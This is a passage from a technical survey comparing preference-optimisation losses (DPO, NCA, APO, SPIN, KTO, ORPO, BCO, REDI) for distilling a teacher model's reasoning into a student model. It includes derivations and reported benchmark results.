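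Ren and Sutherland also found that the fall was worse when the model had been through more SFT before DPO, and Light-R1's student had made eight SFT passes through its hard examples. Their remedy was to include the rejected answers in the SFT stage, to make them more likely before DPO began. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers won 69% of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. However, rejected answers that the student wrote itself are already likely under the student. For this reason, Ren and Sutherland list SPIN, which pairs human-written chosen answers with rejected answers from the model itself, as one of the methods that reduce squeezing.

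Later work tries to weaken the harmful part of the gradient. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images and text, attributes the harm to rejected answers that are too easy to tell apart from the chosen ones. The loss on such a pair is small, but the push on the rejected answer can still be large enough to do damage. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and displacement as the same effect and attributes it to directions in which the loss curves steeply. It corrects for this in the optimiser and leaves the DPO loss unchanged.

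### Noise contrastive alignment

Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) changes the loss itself. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, derive it from a guessing game. Toss a fair coin to decide whether to sample an answer from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ or from the optimal model $\pi^{*}$, the one that DPO also aims for. Then look at the answer and guess which model wrote it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it was the optimal model is

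$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

The log-ratio on the right is the implicit reward with $\beta=1$. Put the student in place of $\pi^{*}$, write $r$ for its implicit reward, and train it to make the guesses as accurate as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^{*}}\big[\log\sigma(r)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\sigma(-r)\big]$$

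The game concerns one answer at a time, so nothing cancels between two answers, and the loss constrains each reward separately.

Nobody can sample from $\pi^{*}$, but we can reweight samples from the reference model to stand in for it. Take a 0-or-1 reward and a negligible penalty for straying. The optimal model is then the reference model with its wrong answers removed. If the pass rate is $p$, every correct answer becomes $1/p$ times as likely, so correct samples get weight $1/p$ and wrong ones get 0. In a pair with one correct and one wrong answer, the estimated pass rate is one half, so the weights are 2 and 0. Averaging over the two answers gives the pairwise NCA loss, with $r_w$ for the chosen answer's reward and $r_l$ for the rejected answer's:

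$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}}=-\log\sigma(r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-r_l)$$

The chosen answer appears twice, once with a term that raises its reward and once with a weaker term that lowers it. The derivative with respect to $r_w$ is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}}}{\partial r_w}=\tfrac32\,\sigma(r_w)-1$$

which is zero when $\sigma(r_w)=2/3$, or $r_w=\ln 2\approx0.69$. Below that value the loss pulls the chosen answer up, and above it the loss pushes the answer down. The derivative for the rejected answer, $\tfrac12\sigma(r_l)$, is always positive, so training keeps lowering $r_l$, with less and less force.

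At the start of training, NCA raises the likelihood of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected answer with a gradient weight of 0.25 on each, half of DPO's. The first step therefore has the same direction under both losses, so the earlier argument about what a rejected answer adds to that step also applies to NCA.

DPO and NCA behave differently once displacement sets in. Suppose $r_w=-3$ and $r_l=-9$. At $\beta=0.1$, the chosen answer's log-probability has then fallen by 30 and the rejected answer's by 90. The gap between $r_w$ and $r_l$ is 6, so DPO's gradient is $\sigma(-6)\approx0.0025$, and training on this pair has almost stopped. NCA still raises the chosen answer's log-probability, with a gradient of $1-\tfrac32\sigma(-3)\approx0.93$, and barely changes the rejected answer's.

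The target of $\ln 2$ comes from assuming a pass rate of one half for every pair. If half of a model's answers are wrong, removing them doubles the probability of the rest, which raises their log-probability by $\ln 2$. For a problem that the student solves one time in twenty, the same reasoning would give a target of $\ln 20\approx3.0$. The pairwise loss does not include the pass rate, so its target is the same for every problem.

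Chen and colleagues prove that NCA leads to the optimal model if the answers come from the reference model and there are unlimited data and model capacity. A teacher's answers don't meet the first condition, so the weights in the derivation, which correct for the difference between $\pi^{*}$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, are wrong. The pull towards $\ln 2$ depends only on the formula, so NCA still keeps a teacher's answer from becoming less likely, but the proof no longer guarantees that the student reaches the optimal model.

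A reward of $\ln 2$ is also a modest target for a long trace. At $\beta=0.1$, it makes the chosen answer $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as likely as before. That is a rise of 6.9 in log-probability, or about 0.0007 per token over 10,000 tokens. NCA resists any further rise, whereas SFT would keep raising the probability.

### Tests of NCA

Chen and colleagues compared NCA with DPO on two models from Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. They trained on a mix of general chat pairs and UltraInteract, a set of pairs for reasoning tasks. GSM-Plus and SVAMP contain school word problems, MATH contains competition problems, and HumanEval tests programming. The average covers eight tests.

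| Model | GSM-Plus | SVAMP | MATH | HumanEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 28.5 | 26.9 | 5.8 | 28.1 | 24.5 |
| with DPO | 12.1 | 34.1 | 6.4 | 31.7 | 25.5 |
| with NCA | 32.3 | 65.3 | 11.7 | 26.8 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B after SFT | 57.6 | 85.9 | 40.1 | 61.0 | 56.3 |
| with DPO | 55.8 | 67.3 | 35.3 | 47.6 | 50.1 |
| with NCA | 61.5 | 86.8 | 41.6 | 62.8 | 57.9 |

NCA's 10-point lead on the smaller model comes almost entirely from three sets of word problems. Part of the lead may come from imitating the chosen answers. Chen and colleagues had fine-tuned the larger model on UltraInteract's chosen answers before preference training, but not the smaller one, so the smaller model had more to learn from a loss that keeps those answers likely. The larger model is the fairer test and the closer parallel to Light-R1. On that model, NCA scored only 1.6 points above SFT,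 while DPO scored 6.2 points below it.

So the case for NCA rests mainly on the harm DPO did. The chosen answers became less likely under DPO and more likely under NCA, which fits the displacement explanation but doesn't prove it. Both losses used the same $\beta$ and learning rate, taken from an earlier recipe. In their chat experiments, Chen and colleagues found DPO much more sensitive to such settings, so better ones might have prevented some of the 6.2-point loss. Chen and colleagues recommend NCA for mathematics and programming and think DPO may suit general chat better.

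These models are now old, and they wrote short solutions. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* uses NCA throughout its 2026 experiments on mathematical reasoning because the loss is more stable than DPO and treats each answer separately, which makes training easier to analyse. This choice is a sign of confidence in NCA, not a new comparison. Chen and colleagues also have a personal link to Light-R1, as they thank Haosheng Zou, the first author of *360-LLaMA-Factory*, for feedback on the method.

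*ReNCE* (Zhang and Stratos, 2026) tested a related loss on Qwen3-4B. Training with it gave an average score of 63.0 on six mathematics tests, against 57.8 for a version of DPO that regularly drew new samples from the student, and 61.8 for DAPO, a reinforcement-learning method. But ReNCE compares each correct answer with all the wrong ones in a group, so its main term is relative, as DPO's is. A separate penalty limits how far the student moves from its previous version. The result supports learning from several newly sampled answers at once, but has little bearing on whether NCA's target for each answer helps.

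### Adding a likelihood term to DPO

A simpler remedy is to keep DPO and add some SFT on the chosen answer. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)}{|y^{+}|}$$

where $|y^{+}|$ is the length of the chosen answer in tokens and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the new term. They used $\alpha=1$. The student, Llama-2-70B-chat, wrote nearly all the answers on both sides. For GSM8K, a set of school word problems, they added the human-written solutions to the pool of chosen answers, so that problems the student had never solved would still have one. One round of training gave these scores:

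| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 65.2 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on the chosen answers, then DPO | 60.3 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the added term | 73.1 | 17.7 |

On GSM8K, plain DPO made the chosen answers less likely, especially after SFT, while DPO with the added term made them more likely. The larger fall after SFT agrees with Ren and Sutherland's finding that a longer SFT stage makes the fall worse. The combined loss beat both of its parts by a wide margin on GSM8K, so the rejected answers must have contributed something. On MATH it beat SFT by only 0.9 points, which could be chance on 5,000 problems. Three more rounds with fresh samples raised the GSM8K score to 81.6, and two more rounds on MATH raised that score to 20.8.

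Displacement alone does not determine whether DPO will hurt performance. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, plain DPO barely raised the likelihood of the chosen answers but still scored 82.8, against 79.8 for SFT. The added term increased the score to 84.8.

Pang and colleagues warn that they do not know whether the term is necessary when other models wrote the answers. The term also weakens as the answer gets longer, because its force on the chosen answer's implicit reward is $\alpha/(\beta|y^{+}|)$. At $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, that force is 0.05 for a solution of 200 tokens and 0.001 for a reasoning trace of 10,000, while DPO's own force starts at 0.5. A setting that worked on short answers could therefore be far too weak for R1's solutions, and a developer would have to raise $\alpha$ or stop dividing by length.

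The term also cannot repair badly chosen pairs. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that the term stopped the refusal rate from falling, but keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised the rate further. Other variants of DPO, such as SimPO, the REDI loss and length-desensitised DPO, mainly change how much length or the rejected answer counts.

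### Anchored preference optimisation

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that whether the chosen answer should become more likely depends on the student, whereas all these remedies assume that it should. A preference pair records only that one answer is better than another. If the chosen answer would score 8 out of 10 and the student usually writes answers that would score 9, training it to write the chosen answer makes the student worse.

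Their anchored preference optimisation (APO) therefore comes in two versions, which Hugging Face's manual lists among its loss options:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}}=-\sigma(r_w)+\sigma(r_l),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}}=\sigma(r_w)-\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

APO-zero raises the likelihood of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. APO-down lowers both, but lowers the rejected one more. APO-zero is meant for cases where the chosen answers are better than what the student writes, and APO-down for cases where they are worse.

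The next table compares their forces with those of DPO and NCA, first at the start of training and then in the displaced state from the earlier example. A plus sign means training makes the answer more likely.

| Loss | Chosen, at start | Rejected, at start | Chosen, at $r_w=-3$ | Rejected, at $r_l=-9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.0025 | −0.0025 |
| NCA | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.93 | −0.0001 |
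| APO-zero | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.045 | −0.0001 |
| APO-down | 0 | −0.25 | −0.043 | −0.0025 |

APO-zero pushes the chosen answer's likelihood up most strongly when its reward is near zero, and the push weakens as the reward moves away in either direction. It is therefore good at preventing a fall in likelihood but much weaker than NCA at reversing one. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues consider this weakening an advantage, because pairs that have already moved a long way stop dominating the training. APO-zero also has no ceiling at $\ln 2$, so the chosen answer's reward can keep rising.

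A verified pair does not always favour APO-zero, even though the teacher's answer is correct and the student's is wrong, because the rule compares the teacher's answer with what the student usually writes. A student with a pass rate of 0.9 usually writes a correct solution, so the teacher's is better only if it has some other merit. The APO paper suggests, as future work, choosing the version separately for each pair, and in mathematics the pass rate would be an obvious guide.

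### A teacher's revision against a teacher's own answer

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also tested whether the teacher should write a new answer or correct the student's. The student was Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the teacher GPT-4-turbo. In their method, Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), the teacher improves the student's answer while changing as little as possible, and the revision becomes the chosen answer. In the Stronger Preferred comparison set, the teacher answers from scratch, which gives the same kind of pair as Light-R1's. For two more sets, a judge chose between two answers by the student, or between two by other, mostly weaker models.

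All four sets used the same 32,000 chat prompts. The figures below are changes in the student's score on the August 2024 version of MixEval-Hard, a collection of hard questions with known answers, averaged over 18 passes of training. The student's starting score was 40.5.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | SFT | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's revision (CLAIR) | Student's | +0.9 | +2.8 | +4.4 | −3.6 |
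| Teacher's own (Stronger Preferred) | Student's | +2.7 | −4.4 | −12.0 | +0.2 |
| Student's | Student's | +2.6 | +2.7 | +2.2 | +3.1 |
| Other models', mostly weaker | Other models' | +0.4 | +2.9 | +1.3 | +3.5 |

The rule for choosing a version of APO works for the teacher's revisions and for the weaker models' answers. It is less useful when the student wrote both answers, because the four losses then differ by less than a point. It fails for the teacher's own answers, where APO-zero should have been best but was by far the worst, and plain SFT beat every loss that used the rejected answers. On the June version of the test, APO-zero lost only 2.7 points on average, but SFT again beat all the others.

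This result counts against pairing a teacher's solution with a student's failed one, and a loss that protects the chosen answer didn't solve the problem. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute it to the many differences between the two answers that have nothing to do with quality. Rewards changed in much the same way during training on CLAIR, which helped, and on Stronger Preferred, which did harm, so a developer watching only the reward logs could not have told which training was useful.

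The damage may be less in Light-R1's case because its student had already learned to write like its teacher and a verifier had checked the chosen answers, while Llama-3 went straight into training on another model's chat answers. Light-R1 also made far fewer updates, about 188 in one pass through its pairs, compared with 36,000 for Llama-3's eighteen passes through 32,000 pairs in batches of 16. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that rewards under DPO first rose, as under APO-zero, and only later fell, as under APO-down. A short run may therefore end before the chosen answer has lost much probability.

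The gap between DPO and APO-zero on CLAIR also fits Razin and colleagues' account. A revision shares much of its text with the original, which makes the useful difference easier to learn but probably also makes displacement more likely, so the choice of loss matters more. The best checkpoint overall, trained with APO-zero, gained 7.65 points on the June version of the test, while the best DPO checkpoint gained 0.55. Both figures are inflated because the researchers chose each checkpoint by its score on the test itself, but they did this for both losses.

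In the counting example, a CLAIR-style teacher would keep the student's first lines, replace "4 × 6 = 24" with the least common multiple, 12, and correct the arithmetic after it. The pair would then differ mainly at the mistake, unlike a pair with an ordinary teacher-written solution. In this experiment, the teacher revised chat answers cut to 512 tokens. A reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens is harder to repair this way because everything after the mistake may depend on it. If the student's whole approach was wrong, the teacher has to write a new solution.

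## Other recipes that set a teacher's answers against the student's own

A year before Light-R1, *Orca-Math* (Mitra, Khanpour and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) trained the small model Mistral-7B to solve school word problems, using its own mistakes and the solutions of a stronger teacher, GPT-4-Turbo. The solutions were a few lines of arithmetic, far shorter than R1's traces, but the experiments also tested the effect of leaving out the student's own correct answers, a comparison that 360ZhiNao never published.

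### Orca-Math: three rounds of practice

The first round was one pass of SFT on 200,000 problems with solutions from the teacher, GPT-4-Turbo. In the second round, the student attempted every problem four times, and GPT-4 compared each attempt's final answer with the teacher's. Mitra and colleagues treated the teacher's solution as correct, so a mistake in it could turn a correct attempt into a rejected answer.

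They then paired every correct answer, whether the teacher's or the student's, with every wrong attempt at the same problem. The student got all four attempts right on about 80,000 problems, so for those they used wrong answers from other problems. The third round repeated these steps with new attempts by the second round's model.

They compared DPO with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which *KTO* (2024) introduced. In KTO, each answer has its own label, desirable or undesirable, and the loss compares the answer's implicit reward with a shared baseline instead of with the reward of a paired answer. The method is named after two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point.

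The scores are for GSM8K, where the model scored 79.9 after the first round. In the third round, training with each preference loss started from the second-round KTO model.

| Loss | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| More SFT on the teacher's solutions | 81.5 | 80.4 |
| DPO | 84.2 | 84.9 |
| KTO | 85.1 | 86.9 |

KTO gained 5.2 points in the second round and 1.8 in the third, while a third pass of SFT made the model slightly worse. With 1,319 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 1 point. It is therefore fairly certain that preference training beats more SFT, but KTO's lead over DPO could be due to chance.

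Mitra and colleagues then repeated the second round with only the teacher's solutions as correct answers, which is Light-R1's pairing. DPO and KTO each scored 2.3 points lower, at 82.0 and 82.8, and lost most of their advantage over plain SFT. This is evidence against using the teacher alone, although the comparison also changed the amount of training. For example, a problem with three correct student attempts and one wrong one gives only one pair instead of four when the student's correct answers are excluded.

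The borrowed wrong answers also mattered, but mainly for DPO. Without the 80,000 problems that needed them, DPO's second-round score fell to 60.7, almost 20 points below the model it started from, while KTO's barely changed. Likelihood displacement is a plausible cause, because a failed attempt at the same problem may share most of the chosen answer's wording, whereas an answer to a different problem has little in common with it. Mitra and colleagues did not report the likelihoods needed to test this.

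Later recipes sometimes use the teacher only as a fallback. *CoME* (2026), which trains models to operate phones, uses the model's own best correct trajectory as the chosen answer, and uses the reference trajectory only when every sample is wrong.

### SPIN: every student answer rejected

In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) dropped the check for correctness. Their method, SPIN, always treats the answer from the SFT data set as chosen and the student's answer as rejected, even if the student's answer is right. They describe the chosen answers as human, but their experiments used UltraChat, a set of dialogues written by OpenAI's models, so in practice SPIN also set a teacher's answers against a student's.

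The justification for the method is a game between two players. The main player gives each answer a score $f(x,y)$ and tries to score the data set's answers above the opponent's. The opponent tries to write answers that the main player scores highly, with a penalty of weight $\lambda$ for moving away from its previous version. DPO is derived from the same optimisation problem as the opponent's, and the solution is known. If $p_t$ is the opponent in round $t$, its best reply is proportional to $p_t\,e^{f/\lambda}$.

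Now restrict the main player's scores to the form

$$f(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}$$

where $p_\theta$ is a language model. The opponent's best reply is then $p_\theta$ itself, so training the main player also produces the next opponent. With the usual logistic loss, the result is DPO with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$ and the previous round's model as the reference.

Chen, Deng and colleagues show where one round would end if training were perfect:

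$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Once the student's distribution matches the data, the ratio in brackets is 1 for every answer and the student stops changing. The paper also proves the converse: a student that doesn't match the data can lower its loss for a suitable $\lambda$. This assumes that some setting of the student's weights can reproduce the data's distribution exactly.

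The exponent can make the student overshoot the teacher. Suppose the teacher restates the problem at the start of 60% of its solutions and the student does so in 50%. With $\lambda=1$, a round trained to its optimum would bring the student to 60%. With $\lambda=0.1$, a common setting for DPO, it would bring the student to 98%, because the tenth power magnifies the small difference between them. SPIN's next round would then push the student back down. A recipe with only one round can't make this correction, although a small learning rate normally stops the student well short of that optimum.

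The experiments started from a Mistral-7B model already trained with SFT on UltraChat, and used 50,000 of the same prompts. The average score on six general tests rose from 58.1 to 60.8 in the first round, to 62.1 in the second and to 63.2 after two more. Additional passes of SFT added less than 1 point. The GSM8K score alone rose by more than 10 points in the first round. UltraChat is general conversation and nobody had checked any arithmetic, so the pairs probably taught the student to write out its answers better, which helped it use mathematics it already knew.

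### Correctness and style

SPIN makes it easier to distinguish two things a student can learn from a preference pair. It can learn to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones, and to prefer the teacher's style to its own, including vocabulary, layout, length and habits such as checking each step. How much of each a pair teaches depends on who wrote the answers and whether a verifier checked them.

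| Chosen | Rejected | Correctness differs | Author differs | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, correct | Student, wrong | Yes | Yes | Light-R1, Orca-Math |
| Teacher, correct | Student, correct | No | Yes | SPIN, when the student was right |
| Student, correct | Student, wrong | Yes | No | Orca-Math |

If a student's pass rate is 0.8 and the teacher is always right, both answers are correct in four out of five SPIN pairs, so those pairs teach nothing about correctness. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) deliberately removes the difference in correctness from every pair. The chosen answer is a teacher's real reasoning trace, and the rejected answer is a trace that a model reconstructed from the same final response. Both lead to the same result, so training can only teach what the teacher's real traces look like.

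The verifier also changes where training stops. Imagine a student that has come to write exactly as its teacher does, mistakes included, with a pass rate of $p$. Under SPIN, the chosen and rejected answers now come from the same distribution, so the pushes up and down cancel on average. If a verifier keeps only correct answers on the chosen side and wrong ones on the rejected side, the average first step instead follows

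$$\nabla\log p-\nabla\log(1-p)=\nabla\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which raises the odds of a correct answer. The lesson about correctness therefore survives after the student has nothing left to learn about style.

Until then, the student learns both things from the pair at once, and style may well dominate. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) measured how much a teacher's predictions differed from a student's at each token of the student's own text. The difference was about 3.5 times larger at style tokens than at mathematical ones. The study concerns distillation from token probabilities, without pairs, but pairs that contrast the two models' answers contain the same differences in wording.

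Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, come closest to measuring how much learning the teacher's style harms the student. They sampled wrong answers from Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning switched off, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro correct them while keeping the student's wording. They discarded any correction in which more than 60% of the text was new. For comparison, they also trained on solutions that Gemini wrote from scratch. Both kinds of chosen answer were correct, so the main difference was how far the text departed from the student's own.

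| Chosen answers | Loss | Number | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-8B before training) | – | – | 46.8 |
| Gemini's own solutions | SFT | 4,000 | 41.0 |
| Gemini's corrections | SFT | 4,000 | 50.5 |
| Gemini's corrections | DPO | 4,000 | 46.9 |
| Gemini's corrections | BCO | 4,000 | 52.1 |
| Gemini's own solutions | BCO | 2,000 | 44.1 |
| Gemini's corrections | BCO | 2,000 | 49.0 |

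With 2,000 pairs and the same loss, corrections raised the average over six tests by 2.2 points, while Gemini's own solutions lowered it by 2.7. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had found the same pattern in chat, and it holds here for mathematics with checked answers. As in that experiment, though, the student had not first been trained with SFT on the teacher's solutions, and the answers were short, at most about 8,000 tokens.

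BCO, or binary classifier optimisation, treats the two answers as separate yes-or-no decisions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}}=-\log\sigma(r_w-\delta)-\log\sigma(\delta-r_l)$$

Here $\delta$ is a running average of all the chosen and rejected rewards. Lin and Han attribute DPO's poor result to its loss depending only on the gap between the two rewards, since the chosen answer's reward stopped growing while the rejected answer's collapsed. This explanation is incomplete, because subtracting $\delta$ makes BCO depend largely on the gap too. If every pair had the same two rewards, $r_w-\delta$ would be half the gap. BCO would then differ from DPO mainly in pushing the rewards apart for longer, because its gradient shrinks with half the gap instead of the whole. A version with $\delta=0$, whose loss does use each answer's reward separately, scored 51.5, too close to BCO's 52.1 to rank them.

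Two reports on other tasks describe unintended effects that outweighed the intended one. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) first trained a model to refuse unsafe requests by pairing human-written refusals with the model's own answers. The model began to refuse too often and lost other abilities. Prompting the model to write the refusals itself avoided both problems. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), the chosen answer always had to be longer than the rejected one. Training halved the share of answers that ran into the token limit, but the models became worse at following an instruction to reply with a single letter. On a test of Hong Kong law, the larger model's score fell from 89.3 to 77.4 because 29 of its 84 answers no longer began with the letter.

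In *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher is the student model itself with extra information in its prompt. The chosen answers should therefore be close to the student's own style, but their quality is limited by what the model can do with that information.

### Old mistakes and fresh ones

Not all style differences are harmful, since some of the student's habits cause its mistakes. Singh, Vaddina and Birru (2025), in *ORPO-Distill*, tested whether it matters which model's mistakes are used as rejected answers. They sampled eight solutions per problem from a teacher, the 7-billion-parameter InternLM 2.5, and from each of two students, TinyLlama 1.1B and a 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM. After removing near-duplicates, they paired the teacher's correct solutions with the student's wrong ones.

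Their loss, odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), combines SFT with a contrast between the two answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=-\log\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y^{+})}{\text{odds}(y^{-})}\right),\qquad \text{odds}(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

They set $\lambda$, which here is the weight of the contrast, to 1. ORPO has no reference model, so its loss depends on which answer is more likely now, not on how much each answer's likelihood has changed. When the student's wrong answer starts out far more likely than the teacher's correct one, as in the counting example, the loss starts high and continues to favour the teacher's text strongly until the two are about equally likely. This should make the student learn more of the teacher's style.

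With the InternLM student, SFT on the teacher's solutions scored 40.6 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 42.2 on ARC-Challenge. Adding the teacher's mistakes as rejected answers raised these scores to 41.7 and 45.9. Using the student's mistakes instead raised them to 49.3 and 56.5. This is strong evidence that the student's errors are useful, but part of the gain could come from learning the teacher's style, because the comparison changes who wrote the rejected answers as well as which errors they contain.

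A chat experiment narrows this down by also trying a different student's answers. In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-Chat's answers as the chosen ones and, like SPIN, the student's own as the rejected ones. They sampled each student once, before any training, then trained it with some SFT on the teacher's answers and one pass of DPO. GPT-4o scored the results, with 50 meaning as good as its own answers.

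| Rejected answers | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 47.5 | 47.6 |
| Deliberately poor answers by GPT-4o-mini | 47.7 | 46.9 |
| The other student's | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| The student's own | 49.2 | 49.1 |

Rejected answers from the other student gave only about a third of the gain that the student's own answers gave, which suggests that contrast with a weaker style is not enough by itself. The differences are small for a test of 500 prompts, but the last two rows are in the same order for both students. The judge's scores may also reflect style more than ability, because one 8-billion-parameter student scored 51.8 and its teacher scored 51.7.

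Singh and colleagues tried replacing the student's old mistakes with fresh ones after every pass through the data, as the student improved. They also tried an equal mixture of fresh mistakes and mistakes by the original student. The averages cover five question-answering tests, and the last column gives the GSM8K score for the InternLM student.

| Training | TinyLlama average | InternLM average | InternLM on GSM8K |
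|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's solutions | 37.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| Pairs with fresh mistakes | 39.0 | 50.5 | 47.9 |
| Pairs with the original student's mistakes | 41.4 | 53.9 | 51.3 |
| Pairs with half of each | 43.2 | 55.8 | 52.5 |

Using only fresh mistakes as rejected answers removed more than half of the average gain over SFT, and almost all of the gain on GSM8K. Singh and colleagues suggest that newer mistakes vary less and look more like correct solutions, so they contrast less with the chosen answers. The result also fits the earlier argument that DPO almost reduces to SFT when the current student keeps supplying the rejected answers. However, this experiment used ORPO, which is a different loss, and its rejected answers were all wrong.

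SODA's two students also scored lower when their rejected answers were replaced with fresh ones during training. Their scores fell to 48.5 and 48.1 with replacement after 100 steps, and to 47.8 and 47.4 with replacement after 200 steps, almost back to the SFT scores. No verifier checked the new answers, so some may have been as good as the teacher's, and training would still have made them less likely. A verifier removes that problem for mathematics. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports that even in distillation from token probabilities, fixed samples from the initial student often work better than fresh ones.

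SPIN's later rounds used new samples and still improved the student, but they don't clearly contradict this. From the second round on, Chen, Deng and colleagues trained on the previous round's samples together with the new ones, much like the half-and-half mixture that worked best in ORPO-Distill. They also moved the reference model forward each round. The evidence favours keeping some old mistakes in the set, at least when they are always contrasted with the same teacher answer.

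### Nanbeige4-3B: a teacher's opinion on every token

All these losses apply to a failed answer as a whole and don't indicate which step was wrong. *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, addresses this with a method called dual-level preference distillation. The student has 3 billion parameters, and the teacher is the company's larger model, Nanbeige3.5-Pro.

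The pairs resemble Light-R1's. For each prompt, the developers sampled several answers from the teacher and kept the one an automatic judge scored highest. They then sampled answers from the student and kept only those that were clearly worse. DPO trains the student to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one, while a second loss trains it to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at every position in both answers.

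The second part is new. In the counting example, the student wrote that numbers divisible by both 4 and 6 are divisible by 24. Given the student's text up to just before "24", the teacher should put most of its probability on 12. Training the student to match the teacher there makes the wrong step less likely and the right one more likely, with little change to the sound steps before it. After the mistake, the teacher's probabilities may also favour words such as "wait", so the student can learn to recover from its own errors as well as the teacher's.

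The developers report relative gains over the SFT model of about 8% on AIME 2024 and 2025, 10% on GPQA and 30% on BFCL V4, which tests the use of software tools. An 8% relative gain would raise an AIME score of 70 to about 76. Reinforcement learning also improved scores more when it followed preference optimisation than when it started directly from the SFT model. The final model's scores of 90.4 on AIME 2024 and 85.6 on AIME 2025 include the effect of reinforcement learning.

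The report has no run with only the token-level loss or only the preference pairs, so the token-level loss could account for the entire gain. Token-level matching gives the student much more information than DPO, with thousands of corrections per answer instead of one comparison. But it requires access to the teacher's probabilities and, in its usual form, a token vocabulary shared by both models. A developer who can only buy finished answers from a teacher cannot use it, so preference pairs remain their main way to use the student's mistakes.

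## Pairs written entirely by the teacher: REDI and DeepDistill

A teacher that writes correct solutions also writes some wrong ones, which developers usually throw away. Using these as the rejected answers takes almost no extra work, and nobody has to sample the student or check its attempts. Because one model writes both answers, they differ less in style than a teacher's solution and a student's failed attempt. However, the student may make quite different mistakes from the teacher's. Two 2025 studies took both answers from DeepSeek-R1, and their results give a rough idea of how much a student can gain without training on its own mistakes.

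### REDI: learning from DeepSeek-R1's failures

In *Harnessing Negative Signals*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) call their method reinforcement distillation (REDI). They started from OpenR1-Math-Raw, a public collection of R1's correct and incorrect attempts, and left out one set of easier problems. They counted a trace as correct only if both a rule-based program and a Llama model accepted it. If the two disagreed, they counted the trace as wrong, so some of the rejected answers are probably correct.

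This gave 78,000 correct traces for SFT and 53,000 pairs for preference training. The pairs cover only problems on which R1 failed at least once before it succeeded, so they leave out problems that R1 solved on its first attempt, even if the student often fails on them.

The student was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. During SFT, its score on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, rose for about five passes through the data and then levelled off. Preference training was meant to raise the score further.

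### From SimPO to the REDI loss

The REDI loss is a simplified form of SimPO (simple preference optimisation), which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)}{|y^{+}|}-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)}{|y^{-}|}\right]-\gamma\right)$$

Unlike DPO, SimPO has no reference model and divides each answer's log-probability by its length in tokens, so it compares averages instead of sums. The constant $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen answer's score should exceed the rejected one's.

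Write $\Delta$ for the difference in square brackets. The gradient then has the weight $\beta\,\sigma(\gamma-\beta\Delta)$, which shrinks as the student learns to separate the two answers. If we make $\beta$ very small, the $\sigma$ factor approaches the constant $\sigma(\gamma)$, and every pair gets the same weight however well the student already separates it. Apart from a constant factor, the loss is then just $-\Delta$. Xu and colleagues took this limit and added a weight $\alpha$ on the rejected answer:

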